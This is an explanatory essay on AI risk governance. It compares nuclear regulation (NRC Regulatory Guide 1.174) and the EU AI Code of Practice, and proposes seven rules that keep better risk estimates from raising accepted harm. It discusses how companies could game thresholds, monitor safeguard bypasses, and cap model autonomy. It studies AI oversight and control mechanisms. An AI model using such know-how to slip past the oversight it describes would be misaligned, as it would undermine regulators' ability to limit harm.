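The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, has deliberately used better risk estimates to loosen some of its rules. It uses probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often a plant's equipment and staff would fail in ways that lead to an accident. Since 1995, its policy has been to use these assessments to remove requirements that are stricter than necessary, and the policy also supports adding requirements where an assessment shows a need.

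The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how the agency judges a plant owner's request for a change that would raise risk. The main measure is the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core.

| Increase in the chance of core damage, per reactor-year | How the regulator treats the request |
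| --- | --- |
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total risk is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A second set of caps, each ten times lower, applies to accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can take shelter or leave.

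The guide describes a more generous policy that might have let owners drop any measure that was not essential for adequate protection and either did little to reduce risk or cost more than it was worth. The NRC rejected this policy because its own estimates were uncertain and new safety problems kept emerging even in a mature industry.

The guide calls the lines between the rows "intentionally blurry", so a request slightly above a cap can still succeed if the owner shows, for example, that the calculation overestimates the risk. However, the NRC does not allow this flexibility where an owner may approve its own changes. If the estimated risk is over the cap, the owner must bring the case to the regulator.

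The guide explains how the NRC intends to decide, so it is not evidence of how much total risk has changed since 1995. Owners may also propose other methods. An AI company could copy the structure much more easily than the arithmetic, which relies on nuclear engineers' decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail.

### Which rules limit which kind of risk-taking

A company or regulator could adopt seven rules to keep better estimates from leading to more accepted harm. The table shows whether each rule limits the number of deployments, protects the margin, or prevents a rise in the threshold.

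| Rule | More deployments | Thinner margins | Higher thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State the limit as harm, in advance | No | No | Yes |
| Have someone else set the limit | No | No | Yes |
| Fix the treatment of uncertainty and cap the central estimate | No | Yes | No |
| Budget total risk | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Require notice, reasons and approval for changes | No | If it covers the margin | Yes |
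| Compare forecasts with outcomes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Keep one limit that ignores the estimate | Yes | Partly | Partly |

### State the limit as harm, before seeing the estimate

A limit stated in terms of harm specifies a probability, a severity and a period, such as a chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year that a model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people. If a company writes this down before it tests the model, it cannot decide afterwards that whatever the tests found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues count this protection against motivated reasoning among the main advantages of risk thresholds.

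Stating harm in this way also lets a company be stricter about larger disasters. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit on the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit 100 times stricter.

A company can still use capability thresholds for its everyday decisions, and Koessler and colleagues recommend that it derive them from the limit on harm. Suppose a company estimates that a model scoring 60% on a test of hacking ability would reach that limit. If better research shows that a model would reach it only at 75%, the company can raise the capability threshold without accepting more harm. Outsiders can check that the company is not accepting more harm only if it has published the limit as well as the threshold.

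The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which covers the most advanced AI models, comes close to this rule. Companies that sign it must describe and justify their "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and the safeguards they would need at each level of risk. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, they then decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its risk is acceptable.

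A signatory must confirm the document that contains these criteria at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. By then the signatory may already have most of its test results, so the deadline does not ensure that it sets the limit before seeing the estimate. Signatories must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk they have reached so far. This could help more, because they then know roughly how long they have to settle the criteria for the next level.

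The easiest way to get around a limit on harm is to change what it covers. If a company replaces one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all attacks with ten limits of 1 in 10,000 for different kinds of attack, the total risk can rise to about 1 in 1,000. A company can also choose a short period, since a limit on harm within 12 months leaves out a biological weapon that takes three years to build.

Changing which risks a limit covers can loosen it, even when the change is sensible. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. To simplify licensing, they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, as Koessler and colleagues note, but the risk from one hazard can now be as high as 100 in a million, more than three times its old limit.

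The rule's main weakness is that it depends on estimates that companies cannot yet make well. It also gives them a reason to make those estimates low. A company that is not allowed to change its limit can still deploy a system by lowering its risk estimate, as the German banks appear to have done with their default probabilities.

### Have someone other than the release team set the limit

As the earlier example showed, a deployer that bears only part of the losses from an incident will prefer a higher threshold than the rest of society would. Moving the decision from the release team to another department removes the deadline pressure, but that department still works for a company that does not pay for all the harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds, with companies as the second-best option.

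Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, surveyed experts from governments, universities, companies and civil society in autumn 2024. Of 379 people invited, 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, rather than AI companies or governments alone. They also thought that conflicts of interest could distort the process, and that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Most wanted companies to disclose publicly when a system crossed a threshold.

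The survey shows what informed people think is fair, but not whether thresholds set by several groups work better. The experts did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold, which is the first problem those groups would face. Schuett and colleagues warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

This rule prevents a company from raising its own threshold, but not from shrinking its margins or releasing more systems. A company can weaken the rule by choosing and paying the outsiders, or by controlling what they know about the benefits and costs. It may also put more effort into lowering the estimate, which it still controls.

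Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors each judge one step of a scenario, to make low estimates harder to produce. For a biological attack, one might judge how much an AI model helps with coming up with the idea, and others how much it helps with obtaining, multiplying, preparing and releasing the agent. An assessor who sees only one step cannot easily tell what answer would get the system approved. But each must assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, or the product of their answers will be too low.

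Outsiders may also be too strict. The judges who worried about newspaper coverage faced criticism if they released someone dangerous but almost none if they detained someone harmless. An AI regulator would be in the same position, because people notice a disaster but seldom notice a medicine that an unreleased model would have helped to find. Including patients and others who would benefit from the systems might correct some of this bias.

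### Fix how uncertainty counts, and cap the central estimate

A company can reduce its margin and still comply with a rule that only requires the upper bound on the risk to stay below the threshold. In the earlier example, the upper 95% bound had to stay below 5%. Reducing the standard error from 2 percentage points to 0.5 raised the highest acceptable central estimate from 1.7% to 4.2%.

Adding a second limit, on the central estimate, prevents most of this increase. If the central estimate must also stay at or below 2%, the same improvement raises the highest acceptable central estimate only from 1.7% to 2%. One hundred systems at the limit would then be expected to cause 2 incidents instead of 4.2.

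The cap also limits the damage if the company overestimates its own accuracy. Suppose it believes its standard error is 0.5 percentage points when it is really 2. Without the cap, it could release a system whose true upper bound is 7.5%, but the cap would keep that bound to at most 5.3%, slightly over the limit.

The company must fix the method as well as the numbers, or it can choose whichever calculation gives the most convenient bound. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares its caps with the probability-weighted average of the possible values. It then expects the owner to repeat the calculation under other reasonable assumptions, and the result should generally stay in the same row of the table. An owner that uses a favourable assumption would therefore have to show that the conclusion does not depend on it.

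Plant owners can still benefit from better knowledge when the rule uses the average. Suppose a change is equally likely to raise the yearly chance of core damage by 0.05, 0.5 or 5 in a million. The average is 1.85 in a million, which is above 1 in a million, so the owner must also show that the plant's total risk is low enough. If a new study establishes that 0.5 is correct, the average falls below 1 in a million and the request becomes easier. The regulator has not given up any margin, because the study ruled out the worst possibility.

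The EU's code takes a less mathematical approach. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a company's safety margin must reflect gaps in its tests and the chance that people will get round its safeguards. This covers errors that a standard error leaves out, but gives the company more freedom to choose the width of the margin. Koessler and colleagues add that the margin should be wider for more serious or irreversible harms.

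A company can evade the rule by adjusting its central estimate or by leaving out a danger that it does not know how to measure. The rule blocks some systems that almost certainly meet the 5% threshold. For example, a system with a central estimate of 3% and a standard error of 0.5 points has an upper bound of 3.8%, but it exceeds the 2% cap on central estimates. The cap also weakens the incentive to measure more precisely, because once the standard error is below about 1.8 points, further precision no longer raises the highest acceptable estimate. The company would still benefit from knowing which of its systems are below 2%.

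### Budget total risk across deployments

None of the rules so far limits how many systems a deployer releases. With a 3% threshold and perfect estimates, the deployer in the 100-system example released all 50 of the 1% systems and expected 0.5 incidents. Under a budget of 0.3 expected incidents, it could release only 30 of them.

The budget also limits the effect of a higher threshold. If the deployer raised its threshold to 10%, it could also release the 9% systems, but each would use as much of the budget as nine of the safer ones. For example, it could release three of each kind and still expect 0.3 incidents. The deployer therefore has a reason to use its budget on the systems that bring the most benefit relative to their risk.

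Budgets also have loopholes. If a company counts systems rather than use, it could give one approved model three times as many users without using up any more of its budget. The risk counted against the budget should therefore grow with use. Five companies that each have a budget of 0.3 expected incidents can also cause 1.5 between them, so only a regulator could limit the total.

Splitting a change into small parts is another way to get around a threshold. A nuclear plant owner could ask for ten changes that each raise the chance of core damage by 0.9 in a million. Each would fall in the top row of the table, but a single request for all ten would add 9 in a million and face a stricter test. The regulator therefore expects owners to track the combined effect of their changes and to count earlier ones when they apply again. It uses judgement instead of a fixed cap on the total.

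The NRC lets owners combine several changes in one request, so that improvements offset increases in risk, but owners may not offset a higher risk from common faults with a lower risk from rare events such as earthquakes. The same rule would be sensible for an AI risk budget, because estimates for rare disasters are the least reliable and a company could otherwise use a doubtful improvement there to justify a definite increase elsewhere.

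A budget is no more accurate than the estimates the deployer adds up. In the earlier example, the test gave the wrong result for three systems in ten, so the deployer released systems with an average risk of 3.4% while believing each had a risk of 1%. Over thirty such releases, the deployer would expect 0.3 incidents, but the true expected number would be about 1.

If the estimates are right, the budget costs society $40 million, because each of the 20 safe systems that the deployer must hold back would have brought in $3 million against an expected loss of $1 million. That cost may be worth paying to guard against errors in the estimates, or where the people at risk get none of the benefit.

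### Require notice, reasons and outside approval for changes

The EU's code covers the first two parts of this rule. When a company updates its safety framework, it must record how and why it made the changes, with a version number and a date. It must give the AI Office, which oversees the most advanced models for the EU, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. At least once a year after releasing a model, it must also assess whether the framework is still adequate and list any times it failed to follow it.

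The code does not require approval for updates, so a company can raise its threshold and tell the regulator afterwards. Signing the code is also voluntary, although complying with the underlying law is not. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting argue that the AI Office needs many more specialists, and they want 100 people in its AI safety unit. Without enough staff, the office may not read a company's reasons even when they are fully recorded.

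A stricter version would require notice of, say, 90 days and approval from someone outside the company before any increase in the threshold takes effect. Requiring companies to report changes in how they treat uncertainty would also protect the margin.

A company could avoid asking for approval by calling a change a clarification, for example when it redefines what counts as automated research. The approver could check whether any existing or planned system that would fail under the old wording would pass under the new one. If so, the change needs approval whatever the company calls it.

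The record of a change shows when it was made, but not whether the company had already seen the test results. Independent evaluators working inside the company could find out, but the public would learn little from them if the company could veto their reports.

Such evaluators could also only observe. The company would still decide what to release, and it could send them away unless the law required it to let them stay.

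A law could require companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model, before raising their risk threshold, or both. Approving every release gives the regulator more control but requires it to assess every model. Approving only increases to the threshold is less work, but companies still judge for themselves whether their systems meet it.

A law could also make developers liable when their models harm others. Unlike the other rules, liability would give a company a reason to choose a lower threshold itself, even if nobody supervises the choice, because the company would have to pay for more of the harm.

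A company that will need permission to raise its risk threshold later has a reason to set a high one at the start and to avoid lowering it on a trial basis. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting companies adopt a lower threshold for a stated period, after which the old one returns unless they renew the lower one.

### Compare forecasts with outcomes

A company whose estimates are too low can exceed its threshold, its margin and its budget without knowing it. Banks check for this by counting the days on which they lose more than their models predicted. An AI company could similarly record how many incidents it forecast and how many occurred.

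Serious incidents will often be too few to prove much. The deployer that releases 30 systems, believing each has a 1% risk, has a 26% chance of at least one incident if it is right and about a 65% chance if its test misreads three systems in ten. A single incident is suspicious but could easily be bad luck. Two or more would be much stronger evidence that the estimates are wrong, since there is only about a 4% chance of that many if the estimates are right. But even with the faulty test, there is only about a 27% chance of two or more.

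The company cannot make this comparison for catastrophes, because nobody can wait for several to occur. It can instead test its forecasts of smaller, more frequent events that could lead to one, such as how many users bypass a safeguard each month. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm for this reason. If ten times as many users bypass the safeguard as the company predicted, it should distrust its estimate of the risk of catastrophe, even if no attack has followed.

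Under the nuclear guide, how quickly an owner may make a change depends partly on the amount of monitoring. Where the estimates are uncertain, the regulator expects owners to introduce changes more slowly, in stages, and wants them to detect failing equipment long before it endangers the public. An AI company could likewise open a model to 1,000 users, compare a month of results with its forecast, and only then admit more. The company could still deploy widely in the end, but its risk forecasts would need to be accurate as well as low.

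Under the EU's code, serious incidents and near misses may be reasons to reassess a company's framework early, which gives the company a motive not to find them. It could define an incident narrowly, or monitor less closely and then report that little had gone wrong. A regulator could respond by setting the definitions itself and by planting test attacks to see whether the company notices. Close monitoring is expensive and means that someone reads more of what people type into AI systems.

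A good record on small harms may not carry over to large ones. A company might conclude that a safeguard works because ordinary criminals have tried and failed thousands of times to get around it, even though a well-funded group would succeed on its first attempt.

### Keep one limit that does not depend on the estimate

If the estimate is wrong in a way nobody has thought of, every rule that uses it can fail at once. Suppose a faulty test reports a 0.1% risk for each of 100 systems whose true risk averages 5%. All of them pass a 3% threshold, and together they use only a third of a budget of 0.3 expected incidents. The deployer releases them all, and the true expected number of incidents is 5. If a separate rule had limited releases to 40 a year, and the deployer had chosen them at random, the expected number would have been 2.

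The leverage ratio is such a limit for banks, and it doesn't depend on how risky a bank thinks its loans are. Touzet and colleagues studied the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that a system must meet whatever its estimated risk.

Nuclear plants have to meet two such requirements. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects any change to preserve "defence in depth", meaning several independent barriers against an accident, and to keep sufficient safety margins in the engineering. A risk estimate alone cannot justify removing a barrier, partly because risk models leave things out. The guide's example is how well an organisation is run, which affects safety but cannot yet be included directly in the models.

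The regulator also prefers barriers built into the plant over procedures that staff must remember to follow. For an AI company, the equivalent might be a technical block that stops a model from running commands on outside computers, rather than an instruction to employees to check its work.

Firm guarantees are hard to give for current AI systems, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into systems whose safety can be verified. Meanwhile, a regulator can limit things outside the model that are easier to observe, including its number of users, its computing power, and its ability to act without human approval.

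Of the seven rules, this one gives a company the least to gain from a low estimate. The company can still look for activities the limit does not cover, as American banks did when they moved holdings off their balance sheets. If a rule caps the number of models, for example, a company might release one very large model in place of ten smaller ones.

A simple limit also counts safe and dangerous systems alike. In the example, a cap of 40 releases would keep at least ten of the fifty 1% systems off the market, even if the deployer could identify them perfectly. A deployer with a high threshold might also fill its 40 places with the most profitable systems, including some of the 9% ones. The loss from holding back safe systems grows as estimates improve, because the company becomes more certain that they are safe. A regulator could raise the cap on a fixed review date if several years of forecasts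 had matched the outcomes.
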